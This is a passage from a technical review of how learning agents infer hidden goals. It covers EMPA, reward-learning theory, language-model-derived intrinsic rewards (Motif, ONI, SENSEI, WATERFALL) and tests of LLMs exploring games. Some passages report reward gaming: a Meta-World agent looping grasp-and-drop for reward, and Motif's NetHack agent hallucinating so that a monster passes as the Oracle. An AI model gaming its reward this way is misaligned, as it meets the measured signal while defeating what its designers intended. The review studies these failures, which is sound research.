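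EMPA has a much shorter list of possible targets because it assumes that a game ends only when the number of objects in some class reaches zero. "Collect all the diamonds" fits this form, and so does "reach the flag" if the flag disappears on contact. A game with ten classes has only ten such conditions, although it may have more than one way to win.

These assumptions also determine how EMPA explores. It assumes that contact between the same two classes always has the same effect, so it plans to bring together every pair it has not yet seen touch. When its own character picks something up, EMPA tries that character's contacts again, because a door may open only for a character with a key. Once it learns that it can remove objects of some class, it tries to remove them all. If the last one disappears and the game continues, EMPA can rule out removing that class as a win condition.

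The tests used 90 games, most with four to six levels that shared rules but had different layouts. Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people, about 20 for each game. The people knew which keyboard keys they could press and that they should figure out how each game worked. All objects appeared as plain blocks in random colours, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by sight.

Learning efficiency was the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it was higher on about two-thirds of them. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In *Bait*, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key and then an exit. EMPA completed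 all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps to complete the first two and did not complete the others within a million.

The comparison measures the value of EMPA's built-in knowledge, and Tsividis and colleagues do not present DDQN as a serious model of how people learn. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, and knew which object it controlled and which were walls. DDQN started with images and none of this knowledge. The way EMPA explored was also an important part of its advantage, since versions of EMPA that explored at random failed badly in games that took a long series of steps to win.

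EMPA's hypotheses also use the same description language as the games. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well with a looser match. One hint comes from *Avoidgeorge*, one of their own games, which the player wins by keeping citizens calm for 500 steps. This does not fit EMPA's assumption about winning, but EMPA still learned about as fast as people, probably because the way to lose does fit. The player loses when no calm citizens remain, and wins by avoiding that for long enough.

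People had the useful assumption, which EMPA lacked, that a game has only one win condition. This was true of nearly all the games. People tended to stick with the first win condition they found, while EMPA sometimes kept looking for others.

### Which structures make learning efficient?

Recent theory asks how many attempts an agent needs under different assumptions about rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that sees only its total reward at the end of each episode. Their method finds a policy within ε of the best after roughly

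C d H³ / ε²

episodes. H is the number of steps in an episode, and d measures the complexity of the reward and value functions that the agent considers. C, the *coverability*, is small when a single mix of situations can represent what all the agent's policies would encounter.

One assumption is that the agent's candidate reward functions include a close match to the true one, much as Bayesian inference requires the true target to be among its candidates. Another, called *completeness*, is that the agent can also represent the results of looking one step ahead. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that completeness is unnecessary when actions have predictable effects.

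Under these conditions, an agent that sees only the total reward learns almost as efficiently as one that sees every reward. But a simple reward formula alone does not guarantee this. The same paper constructs two-step tasks in which the agent already knows the effects of its actions and the reward formula has d unknown numbers. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with d if the agent sees only the total, but no faster than about d² if it sees the reward after each step.

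Chen, Jia and colleagues also prove that if an agent first finds the reward function that best fits its history and then explores as if that function were correct, it can get stuck, never collecting the evidence that would correct its mistake. Their method chooses the reward function and the plan together, and favours combinations in which the plan would earn high rewards and the reward function still fits the history.

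Dividing a task into parts can help too. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) derives a bound for sparse-reward tasks that consist of smaller subproblems. This bound is lower than the one for treating the task as a whole by a factor equal to the number of high-level states.

*What Fundamental Structure in Reward Functions Enables Efficient Sparse-Reward Learning?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) studies rewards that the agent sees only occasionally. It arranges the rewards in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 10,000 entries, which the agent has to learn separately if the table has no structure. If each entry is the product of one number for the state and one for the action, the agent only needs to learn 1,010 numbers. More generally, the method works for tables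 made from a few such patterns, plus some exceptions and noise. The agent must also have some chance of exploring every relevant entry.

The theorem offers little help with a single hidden target. A table with one reward and 9,999 zeros has a simple pattern, but the proof requires *incoherence*, meaning that the information is spread across the table, so the agent can only find the target by elimination. On 26 Atari games, the method had a higher average score than a strong baseline (1.42 against 1.25, where 1 is human level), but the error ranges overlapped. It gave no benefit on a simulated humanoid, where the rewards lacked the required structure and the system detected that its estimates were unreliable and stopped using them.

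### When the assumption is wrong

An agent can easily mistake a shaping bonus, which is an extra reward for progress, for the reward for reaching its target. Suppose an agent plays DoorKey with the reward machine from the table and assumes that rewards come only on success. When it picks up the key and receives 0.2, it will conclude that its target was to hold the key. If it also knows that success ends the episode, it can notice the contradiction when the game continues.

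Bonuses can distract an agent even when it is not trying to infer anything. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, ARM-FM's first reward values led the agent to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, and a person had to adjust them. Creus Castanver and colleagues prove a looser relative of Ng and colleagues' shaping theorem: the added rewards preserve the best policy if no loop through the stages gives a net gain in reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent can earn without finishing. They state that all their machines meet these conditions, but the Meta-World machine in their appendix does not. It gives 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for grasping it, then subtracts 0.4 and returns to its first stage if the agent loses hold of the object. The agent therefore gains 0.2 each time it approaches, grasps and drops the object.

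A step penalty can mislead in the opposite direction, because an agent that takes −0.1 to mean a wrong move will turn back from a correct route. It can avoid this by treating the reward rule as another unknown. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two explanations: every step brings −0.1, or only wrong moves bring −0.1 and half of all moves are wrong. If five different moves all bring −0.1, the probability of a constant penalty rises to 32/33, or about 0.97.

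Even an agent that understands the penalty for each step may behave badly if it aims only to maximise reward. If it expects to search for another 30 steps before earning a reward of 1, continuing is worth −3 + 1 = −2. Walking into a hazard that ends the episode with −1 would then give a higher total reward.

The way an episode ends can mislead an agent as much as rewards can. In Wu and colleagues' example, sitting on the sofa before visiting the toilet ends the episode with no reward. An agent that assumes such an ending means the action was forbidden will avoid the sofa from then on, even though sitting on it is the last step of the task.

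## What does a vision-language model's background knowledge add?

Before the first reward, an agent has only its prior for choosing between candidate targets, and in most of the methods so far a designer wrote the list of candidates. A vision-language model can propose targets that no designer listed and rank the candidates before any reward arrives. EMPA was limited to win conditions in which no objects of some class remain. A model trained on text and images can also propose stacking two blocks or putting a ball in a bin, because people write about doing such things.

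### From an image to a first test

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) show in *SENSEI* how a model can get from an image to things worth trying. They gave GPT-4o one picture of Robodesk, a simulated desk with a robot arm, and asked it to describe the scene, say what the agent was, and suggest useful behaviour to explore. The model named a robot arm, coloured buttons, a red ball, a green cube and a blue block, and took the arm to be the agent. It then suggested likely uses for the objects: pressing the buttons to see what changed, grasping and moving the other objects, stacking them, and sorting them by colour or shape.

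These suggestions can serve as candidate targets. Several match tasks built into Robodesk, such as pressing the buttons and stacking the blocks. Sorting by colour matches none of them, and the answer leaves out the drawer and the sliding cabinet, which also have built-in tasks.

The agent then has to choose which candidate to test first, and a less probable one can be the better choice if it is quicker to test. Suppose the model gives stacking the blocks a probability of 0.3 and pressing the red button 0.1, and that stacking takes 60 steps and pressing takes 10. Trying the button first delays the stack by 10 steps, which matters only if stacking is the task, so the expected delay is 0.3 × 10 = 3 steps. Trying the stack first gives an expected delay of 0.1 × 60 = 6 steps, so it is better to try the button first.

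A ranking helps most when there are many candidates. Without one, the room with 1,000 equally likely arrangements took about 500 tests on average. Suppose a model picks out ten arrangements that together have a probability of 0.9, and the agent tries those first. If these probabilities are right, the agent needs about 56 tests on average (0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 505.5), and the first test is expected to yield 0.44 bits of information instead of 0.01. If the true arrangement is one of the other 990, the agent needs about five more tests on average than it would without the model. A wrong ranking adds so few tests only if the feedback is reliable and the agent keeps the other 990 arrangements on its list.

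### How much people depend on familiar appearances

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps people in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a platform game in which a character must pick up a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The only reward came at the end. They then redrew the game in several ways that hid familiar cues but left the layout, rewards and shortest route unchanged. A separate group of 120 people played each version. The players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

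| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
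| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain objects sit among many similar blocks that do nothing | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues about objects are missing | about 20 | about 40 | about 9 times the original |

The same changes also made it harder to avoid hazards and find a route, so longer times alone do not show that people had trouble finding the target. The order in which people visited the objects is better evidence. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did, so people had been using the pictures to decide where to go and in what order.

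Hiding which things were objects slowed people more than hiding what the objects were. Some of the benefit therefore comes from a general assumption that anything that stands out is worth visiting, and an agent can use this assumption without naming any object. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty of the last version, because many players gave up before finishing. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to encourage people to finish.

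To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, the researchers trained a curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding the objects' identities, the objects themselves or the walkable areas made little difference to the number of steps it needed. Only the loss of visual similarity slowed it, nearly doubling the steps, which the researchers attribute to the type of neural network it used. The agent had no prior knowledge of keys and doors for the changes to disrupt, and it needed about 4 million actions to finish a game that people finished in about 3,000.

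### Turning a model's preferences into rewards

A model's knowledge of keys and doors does not make it good at controlling a character or a robot arm. Several methods therefore use the model only to rate outcomes, and train a separate agent to bring about the highly rated ones. The rating serves as an *intrinsic reward*, which comes from the agent's own software rather than from the environment.

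*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and a new layout in each game. NetHack shows a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10 to 20% of its screens. The researchers gave pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a text-only language model from Meta, and asked which was the better sign of progress, or whether neither was.

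They then trained a small network to give each message a score r that agreed with about 500,000 of these comparisons. Under the formula they used, the probability that the model prefers message 1 to message 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

A message that scores 2 points more than another should be preferred 88% of the time. The researchers used the scores as rewards to train an agent to play by ordinary reinforcement learning. They removed low scores, which were unreliable, and reduced the reward each time a message recurred within a game, so that the agent would not keep repeating one rewarding event.

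Llama 2's standard prompt named the game and included hints to prefer players who raise their score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. An agent trained only on the resulting rewards reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. In two tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, the agent made progress, while agents trained on the environment's reward, alone or with a standard novelty bonus, never succeeded.

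A "zero-knowledge" version of the prompt replaced the hints with a request for the model to state the goal of NetHack. Agents still scored well, though clearly lower than with the hints. But the prompt still named NetHack, a 1987 game that has been written about at length, so Llama 2 could recall the game's aim, retrieving the Amulet of Yendor, without inferring anything from play. Another language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter and would have been a poor judge.

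Messages about doors and corridors helped so much because Llama 2 gave high ratings to events that tend to come before success, which shortens the wait for a reward. However, the agent cannot tell from a high rating whether an event is the target or a step on the way to it. The reasons behind the ratings could also be faulty. In one comparison, Llama 2 chose a message about a staircase over one about solid stone because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, but the message described a staircase going up.

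Motif also needs a varied collection of messages before it starts. Its messages came from agents trained for a billion steps to raise the game score, so even the Motif agents that received no environment rewards benefited indirectly from the score. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that doesn't need messages collected in advance. As the agent plays, a language model on another computer labels the messages the agent encounters, and the agent's reward changes as labels arrive. In the simplest version, the model marks each message as helpful or unhelpful for making progress, and the system reuses the label when the message recurs. A second version trains a classifier on the labels, and a third learns from comparisons between messages, as Motif does.

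The classifier version matched Motif on every task except finding a character called the Oracle. Agents gained experience, explored, collected gold and went deeper into the dungeon even without any reward from the environment. The model labelled no more than about 0.04% of what the agents observed. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of those labels, the look-up version did much worse, but the classifier did about as well as before because it could classify messages the model had never labelled.

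A simple method that compared the words in each message with the words in a description of the goal performed almost as well as ONI and Motif on the main tasks, so the early part of NetHack may not need much understanding. ONI did better with more complex goals. When the goal was to collect gold without killing, and then to kill without collecting gold, the word-matching method produced two agents that behaved almost identically, while ONI produced agents that pursued the right goal in each case.

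SENSEI extends the approach to images, which matters for robots because their surroundings do not come with text descriptions. GPT-4 compares pairs of images and picks the more interesting one, and a small network learns to predict these choices. The agent also builds a *world model*, which represents its surroundings and how its actions change them, and learns to predict how interesting a situation will be. In dull situations, it heads for more interesting ones. Once it reaches one, it gives more weight to actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

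On Robodesk, this agent interacted with most objects more often than agents driven by uncertainty or novelty alone, one of which mostly stretched its arm. Sancaktar and colleagues told GPT-4 what would count as interesting in the main experiment, such as holding an object or opening the drawer. In another version, the model relied on its own description of the desk, which left out the drawer, and the agent interacted with objects about as often. The model judges each new pair of pictures, so it can still give a high rating to an outcome missing from its first list.

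GPT-4 had some help from the researchers. For Robodesk, they used a handwritten test of interestingness to pick pairs of images with a clear contrast. In MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on NetHack, GPT-4 sometimes mistook the entrance stairs for the exit, so the researchers replaced the entrance with plain floor. The MiniHack prompt also stated that finding items and exploring rooms were crucial. With this help, the agent found keys and opened locked doors without knowing the reward, and it completed both tasks more often than the agent driven by uncertainty. When the researchers later revealed the reward, the world model helped the agent learn the tasks, and on one of them it learned 10 to 100 times faster than a standard method that started from nothing.

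### Learning rules, tasks and reward programs

Background knowledge can suggest the right aim but get the details wrong. For example, a wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks in Minecraft, but one piece of wood and a nearby table in Crafter, a simpler game in the same style. In *From Laws to Motivation*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had a language model correct such details using records of human players. The model compared the situation before and after each action, in both successful and failed attempts, and wrote down what the action required, used up and produced.

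A language-model agent with these lessons in its prompt scored 12.9 on Crafter's measure of achievements. It scored 8.4 with information from the paper that introduced the game, which omits the recipes, and 2.0 with only the names of the actions. Chen, Xiao and colleagues also had the model turn the lessons into code that rewarded a reinforcement learning agent the first time it took each action under the right conditions. That agent scored 9.7%, or 12.3% with an added penalty for attempting actions whose conditions it had not met. Human experts score about 50%. The only comparison agent without these rewards scored 0.9%, but it had no training steps, so the results are weak evidence of how much the rewards contributed.

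In this method, the list of achievements gives the model its targets, so it only has to learn how to reach them. The records also come from people who had worked out what was worth doing, and an agent in an unfamiliar place has no such records.

CuES, which explores an environment and turns what it finds into practice tasks, also has a model propose the goals. The model receives a description of the environment and the available actions, and optionally some example goals. It searches short stretches of its own history for sequences that would make a sensible task. The system also writes easier versions, with hints, of the tasks that prove possible.

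Mai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on these tasks. Its success rate rose from 14% to 45% on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, from 24% to 64% on a shopping website, and from 32% to 44% on a test of using software tools. None of these tests involves an embodied agent. The gains are measured against the same model before training, so some of the improvement may come from practising almost any workable task in the environment.

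The generated tasks can drift from the ones the agent will later be tested on. On the shopping site, the researchers found that giving the explorer a list of relevant concepts raised the share of proposed tasks that an agent could do from 17% to 21%, but also nearly tripled a measure of the distance between the generated tasks and the site's real ones.

*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of an embodied agent with no instruction. It gave a vision-language model images of an environment and the part of its code that defines what the agent can observe and do, but withheld the task, the environment's reward, the length of an episode and the rules for how the environment changes. The model wrote ten reward programs, each in the style of a different "persona" so that the programs would differ, and a separate agent learned to maximise each one.

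At intervals, a vision-language model compared pairs of these agents from images of their behaviour and judged which was doing better, without access to rewards or success rates. To limit the number of comparisons, the researchers paired agents with similar records, as in Swiss-system chess tournaments. The model then decided whether to keep, drop or rewrite each program, or to stop because an agent appeared to have finished the task.

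The four test environments were a locked room with a hidden key; a corridor blocked by a door, a fire and an enemy; a two-chamber dungeon with a guardian; and a robot arm that had to press one button to uncover another. When the agent could see only what it had discovered, WATERFALL succeeded more often than the alternatives, even though several of them had descriptions of the goal or true success rates. A version that never revised its first programs stayed at zero success in the one environment where the researchers tested it, so the model's first guess was not enough, and it needed feedback on what its rewards had led to.

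In the dungeon, the judge picked the agent with the higher true success rate in 169 of 180 comparisons (93.9%) without being given the target. Two agents had clearly solved the task by then, which made many of the comparisons easier. Triantafyllidis and colleagues also checked all eleven cases in which the model had decided to stop. Ten met their standard, which required at least eight of ten training runs (or four of five for the robot arm) to succeed in half or more of their recent attempts.

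These results are strong for a system given no statement of the goal, but the goals were conventional. Keys open doors, chests hold treasure, and the robot's task ends with a traffic light turning green. Appearances were not always reliable, however, because the dungeon contains a false chest that ends the game in failure. Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several objectives, and they do not claim that observation identifies a single intended reward.

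### Interesting outcomes and scored outcomes

A model or a person can rate an outcome as interesting or sensible when the environment doesn't reward it, or overlook an outcome that the environment does reward. Dubey and colleagues showed this in people with a small game in which a robot stands near a princess and the empty space around them contains hidden rewards. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

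SENSEI reports a related problem in a MiniHack task that ends when the agent opens a chest with a key. One version of the agent pursued only the model's ratings, without the extra weight on unpredictable actions. It often fetched the key and reached the chest, but then stayed near it. Being beside the chest with the key already counted as interesting, and opening the chest would have ended the task, leaving no more interesting states to visit. The model had correctly identified the objects that mattered, but its ratings gave the agent no reason to complete the task.

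In NetHack, by contrast, Motif's agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts at the Oracle task, which normally requires a long and dangerous descent, yet it almost never went past the first level. It killed a particular monster, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate. Other monsters then appeared in random forms, and if one nearby looked like the Oracle, the game recorded a success. Agents trained on the environment's reward alone did not discover this, although it would have earned them that reward, because the environment tested only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, whatever the designers had meant.

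With a reworded prompt of nearly the same meaning, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The new wording had slightly altered the model's preferences, and training turned that into a different way of succeeding. If an agent's idea of its target depends on such details, success with one prompt is weak evidence that the model's background knowledge had identified the target.

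### What a wrong prior costs

How much contrary evidence an agent needs depends on how confident the model was and how reliable the feedback is. Suppose a model gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a false target over the true one, and each test points to the wrong target 10% of the time. A result that contradicts the false target has a probability of 0.9 if the other target is right and 0.1 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each such result divides the odds by 9:

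| Contrary results | Odds for the false target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.14 to 1, or about 7 to 1 against |

Three contrary results are therefore enough to overturn the prior. A misleading result multiplies the odds by 9, which cancels one contrary result, so the agent needs 3.75 tests on average. Even if the prior odds were a million to one, seven contrary results would be enough. Unreliable feedback adds many more tests than a confident prior does. If tests mislead 40% of the time, each contrary result divides the odds by only 1.5, and the agent needs 12 more contrary results than supporting ones, which takes about 60 tests on average.

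The calculation assumes that the agent runs the tests, but an agent with a confident prior has little reason to run them. A test with a 10% error rate provides an expected 0.53 bits of information when the odds are even, but only about 0.025 bits when they are 99 to 1. The players in the princess game never ran a test that could have corrected them. An agent that mistakes an unfamiliar game for a known one can fail in the same way.

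Updating alone cannot recover a target that the model gave a probability of zero or never named, just as it could not find the rule "anything but red". The agent also needs a way to notice that its list is incomplete. For example, it can reserve 5% of its prior for "something else" and assume that each result has a probability of 0.5 under that option. If three results in a row each had a probability of only 0.1 under everything on the list, the probability of "something else" rises from 5% to 87%. The agent then has good reason to ask the model for new candidates, though it still does not know the target.

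Most of the systems described here have no such mechanism, nor do they update a probability for each target. Motif and SENSEI fix the model's preferences before the agent starts training, and ONI never queries the model about the same message twice. Even if the environment's rewards contradict those preferences, the intrinsic reward stays the same and keeps pulling the agent towards the model's first judgement. WATERFALL does revise its reward programs, but its judge is never given the environment's reward. If the judge's criterion for success is wrong, it can keep selecting agents that meet that criterion.

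## Can a model find a hidden reward by running its own tests?

A model that chooses actions and sees their rewards can test its own guesses about the target, unlike the judge in WATERFALL. To do so, it has to pick an informative test, carry it out, see what happened and draw the right conclusion. A low final score does not show which step failed.

Several studies from 2024 and 2025 gave problems of this kind to general-purpose models without training them on the tasks. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the scores only show what models could do then. The study designs are still useful because some measured choosing tests, seeing the results and drawing conclusions separately.

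### Choosing the next object in Feature World

Sawyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind first posted their study in 2024 and revised it in October 2025. Their text game, *Feature World*, is similar to the earlier example with blue cubes and red spheres. In some games the rule is a single colour or shape. In the others, called conjunction games, the objects also have textures, and the rule is a particular pair of features.

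The researchers told the model in the prompt that its goal was to find the rewarding property in as few steps as possible, that every reward was 0 or 1, and that exactly one property (or one pair) brought a reward. The model therefore started with a complete list of candidates and only had to identify the correct one.

An episode counted as a success if the model found any rewarding object within the maximum number of picks an optimal player could need. Each model played 200 episodes in each condition. For comparison, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes with an optimal strategy of always choosing the most informative pick, and 1,000 with random picks, which could repeat an object.

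Random picking does fairly well on this measure when the rule depends on a single feature. With three colours and three shapes, an optimal player needs at most three picks, and three random picks succeed 70% of the time. Rules that combine two features require more planning. With three colours, three shapes and three textures, there are 27 possible pairs of features, and each object tests three of them. Nine objects can cover all 27, but only if no pair repeats. After a smooth red cube fails, for example, a smooth red sphere would test the combination of smooth and red again.

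| Model | Single-feature rule | Conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Optimal or nearly so, however many colours | Nearly optimal, however many colours |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Optimal or nearly so, however many colours | Clear decline as colours increase |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash | Close to optimal, with some decline | Clear decline as colours increase |
| GPT-4o | Faster decline, but always better than random | No better than random with more than seven colours |

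These results are good evidence that some models from 2025 could choose informative tests for a short list of possible rules. They do not cover the second half of the problem, working out which feature of a successful object was responsible for its success.

### Seeing and concluding in a 3D factory

Sawyer and colleagues checked that second half in *Construction Lab*, a simulated factory where the player uses a laser beam to move objects onto a conveyor belt. If an object has the right property, the machine accepts it and a green light comes on. Otherwise a red light comes on and the belt pushes the object back. Each room has nine objects, one for every combination of three colours and three shapes, and the right property is a single colour or shape. By elimination, a careful player can always identify it within three objects.

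Gemini 1.5 Pro played by giving commands to a person, such as "place the red cube on the conveyor." Every ten seconds, the researchers paused the game and gave the model about a minute of recent video. The model first listed every object on the belt so far and whether the machine had accepted it. In a second step, it chose the next object. The researchers again told the model in the prompt that the right property was something like a colour or shape. They also explained that a rejected object rules out both its colour and its shape, so the model had help with the reasoning too.

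The researchers collected 15 episodes with Gemini choosing, 15 with a person following the optimal strategy and 15 with random choices. They then had Gemini watch the first four attempts in each video and name the correct property. This let them examine several kinds of error:

- **Choice.** Gemini needed significantly fewer objects than random choice to produce enough evidence to identify the property, and came close to the optimal strategy.
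- **Vision.** In 8 of its 15 episodes, the model got an object's colour, shape or result wrong when it listed the attempts, or missed an object altogether.
- **Inference.** Across all 15 episodes, Gemini did not name the property significantly more often than it did after random choices (p = 0.13). Without the episodes that contained vision errors, its accuracy was significantly higher than after random choices and nearly the same as after optimal ones.

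The errors seem to have come mainly from vision, although only seven of Gemini's episodes had no vision errors. Vision errors mattered less while the model was choosing objects, probably because it listed all the attempts again each time and could correct an earlier mistake. It had no later chance to correct mistakes made in the final review. The experiment did not test motor control, because the human performed the movements.

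### Learning across trials in Alchemy

In Feature World, each pick gives immediate feedback about a fixed rule. *Alchemy*, which Sawyer and colleagues converted to text, requires a model to combine evidence from many steps. The player has stones that differ in size, colour and shape, and potions that can change those features. A stone's value depends on its features and ranges from −3 to 15. Putting the stone in a cauldron adds its value to the score.

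The researchers stated the goal: raise the stones' value and put them in the cauldron. They did not reveal the *chemistry*, the rules for what each potion does and which stones are valuable. The chemistry stays the same for an episode of ten trials, but each trial has new stones and potions. So a player can use the first trials to learn what the potions do and the later ones to make valuable stones quickly.

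Some rules hold in every chemistry. For example, potions come in pairs with opposite effects, and a potion always has the same effect on stones with the same features. Some changes are possible only from certain starting points, so a potion that does nothing to one stone may work on another.

Each model played ten episodes in each condition. The researchers compared the scores with those of a perfect player who knew the chemistry and of a simple memoryless strategy of dipping random stones in random potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and, to a lesser extent, o4-mini beat the simple strategy, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not. Gemini scored well from the start and the others started low, and none of the four scored significantly higher in the last five trials than in the first.

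The models apparently failed to turn the record of the episode into general rules. They did not lack information, because the whole record was in the prompt. When the researchers stated the regularities in the prompt without revealing the chemistry, scores rose sharply for every model except Gemini, which improved slightly. Gemini and Claude also began to improve over the course of an episode.

The researchers then withheld the regularities again and had each model write a summary after every trial, based on its previous summary and the latest trial. Average scores rose for all four models, though less than when the regularities were in the prompt. All except o4-mini now improved significantly from trial to trial. Giving the models both the regularities and the summaries helped little more than giving them the regularities alone, which suggests that the summaries contained much of the same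 information. However, the summaries also replaced the full record, so the study does not separate the benefit of writing them from the benefit of having less to read.

After the first trial, Gemini's summary listed four kinds of stone as the most valuable, each worth only 1. By the fifth trial, Gemini had identified large, blue, pointed stones as worth 15, and it put one straight into the cauldron. But it had also wrongly concluded that pink potions have no effect. In the first trial, a pink potion had no effect on a small stone, and the summary recorded which stone Gemini had tried. The fifth summary left out that detail and stated that pink potions have no effect. Gemini had observed the turquoise potion make small purple stones large, and pink always does the opposite of turquoise, so pink should shrink large ones.

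In a final test, the chemistry changed without warning after ten trials. With summaries and part of the background information, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse at first, then recovered fully. GPT-4o had improved before the change, but afterwards neither it nor o4-mini did better than the simple strategy. Without summaries or background information, Gemini's and Claude's performance also collapsed. So a model that can learn one set of rules may still fail to notice when they stop applying.

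### When the prompt states the reward rule

The Animal-AI environment seems well suited to testing whether a model can find a hidden reward. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe it as a virtual laboratory for the kinds of experiment that psychologists run with animals. The agent moves around a square arena 40 times as wide as its body. Its reward starts at 0 and falls slightly at every time step, reaching −1 by the time limit if the agent finds nothing. Some objects add to the reward, as food would, and others reduce it. The agent passes if its total reward reaches a threshold the experimenter sets.

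In the standard set of 900 tasks, colours indicate rewards. Yellow balls give a reward, green balls give a reward and end the episode, and red balls give a penalty and end the episode. The tasks range from walking to a visible ball to using a tool to reach one.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, gave 40 of these tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared the models with 59 children aged six to ten on the same tasks. The models saw one image at a time and wrote short commands to move or turn, up to 30 times per episode. They completed some tasks in the two easiest of the ten levels and few in the harder ones. The children did better at every level.

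However, the model read in its prompt that "the rewards are green and yellow balls" and that red balls and red puddles were deadly. The prompt also contained advice to collect yellow balls first and larger balls before smaller ones, and an explanation of what ramps and movable blocks do. The children had watched a two-minute video about the game. Neither the model nor the children had to discover what was rewarded, so the study compares how well they could pursue a known goal.

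Even so, the result matters for experiments with hidden targets, because if these models could rarely reach a ball they had been told to find, their failure to find an undisclosed one would be weak evidence that they cannot infer it. Some of the difficulty came from the controls. The models often narrowly missed a ball, or turned past one without seeing it because they received no images during a turn, while the children could adjust their movements continuously. A demonstration in the prompt made no consistent difference on the first three levels. To test inference in the same arena, a researcher would have to withhold the colour code and vary it between tasks, since a model may have read about Animal-AI in training.

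### Stating a good strategy and carrying it out

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested models on problems ranging from simple bandits to Atari games. In the bandits, each option, or arm, gave a reward with a fixed, unknown probability. The researchers prompted models to maximise reward either "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" or by finding out which arm that was. With the first wording, models often settled early on a poor arm. The second wording improved their choices, and GPT-4 did best. It was competitive with standard methods such as Thompson sampling when the success probabilities of the two best arms differed by at least 40 percentage points, but struggled when they differed by 20.

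The next test was a five-by-five grid with a single reward. When the prompt gave the reward's location, the models reached it in 95 to 100% of episodes. When the location was random and hidden, the success rate fell to between 27% and 86%, depending on the model and the prompt. The models often returned to cells they had already visited, even though the prompt listed their past moves. Asking for a plan before each move raised GPT-4's success rate from 70% to 84% but lowered Gemini 1.0's from 68% to 27%.

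For the Atari games, the researchers gave GPT-4o four recent frames and the list of actions, and asked which action it would take "to beat the game". They didn't state the aim of any game.

| Game | GPT-4o's score | Human score | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 29.6 | It saw that its character should cross the road |
| Gravitar | 500 | 3,351 | It found its ship and fired at an enemy |
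| Solaris | 600 | 12,326 | It recognised hostile ships and fired |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | It named the key as its goal but could not reach it |
| Pitfall | −158 | 6,464 | It knew that it should jump over the pit but mistimed the jump |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | It did not recognise its own character |

The model could often describe a sensible aim but not carry it out, which Sasso and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap". They support the "knowing" part with selected moments from play, without a count of how often the model was right. The games are also decades old and widely discussed, so GPT-4o may have learned their aims from its training data. Its prompt didn't include earlier actions and rewards, so it had little chance to discover an aim by testing.

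Sasso and colleagues also combined the model with a reinforcement learning agent in Freeway, where the model's strategy was right and the movements were simple. When the model occasionally chose the actions, the agent learned faster than it did alone or with a novelty bonus. They chose Freeway as a near-ideal case and present the gain as an upper bound.

### Improving from scores alone

In in-context reinforcement learning, each new prompt contains the model's earlier attempts and the reward each one received. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from this record. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) used this method with no feedback except numbers labelled "Reward". Some prompts asked the model for an answer unlike its earlier ones, and others asked for the best answer it could give based on them.

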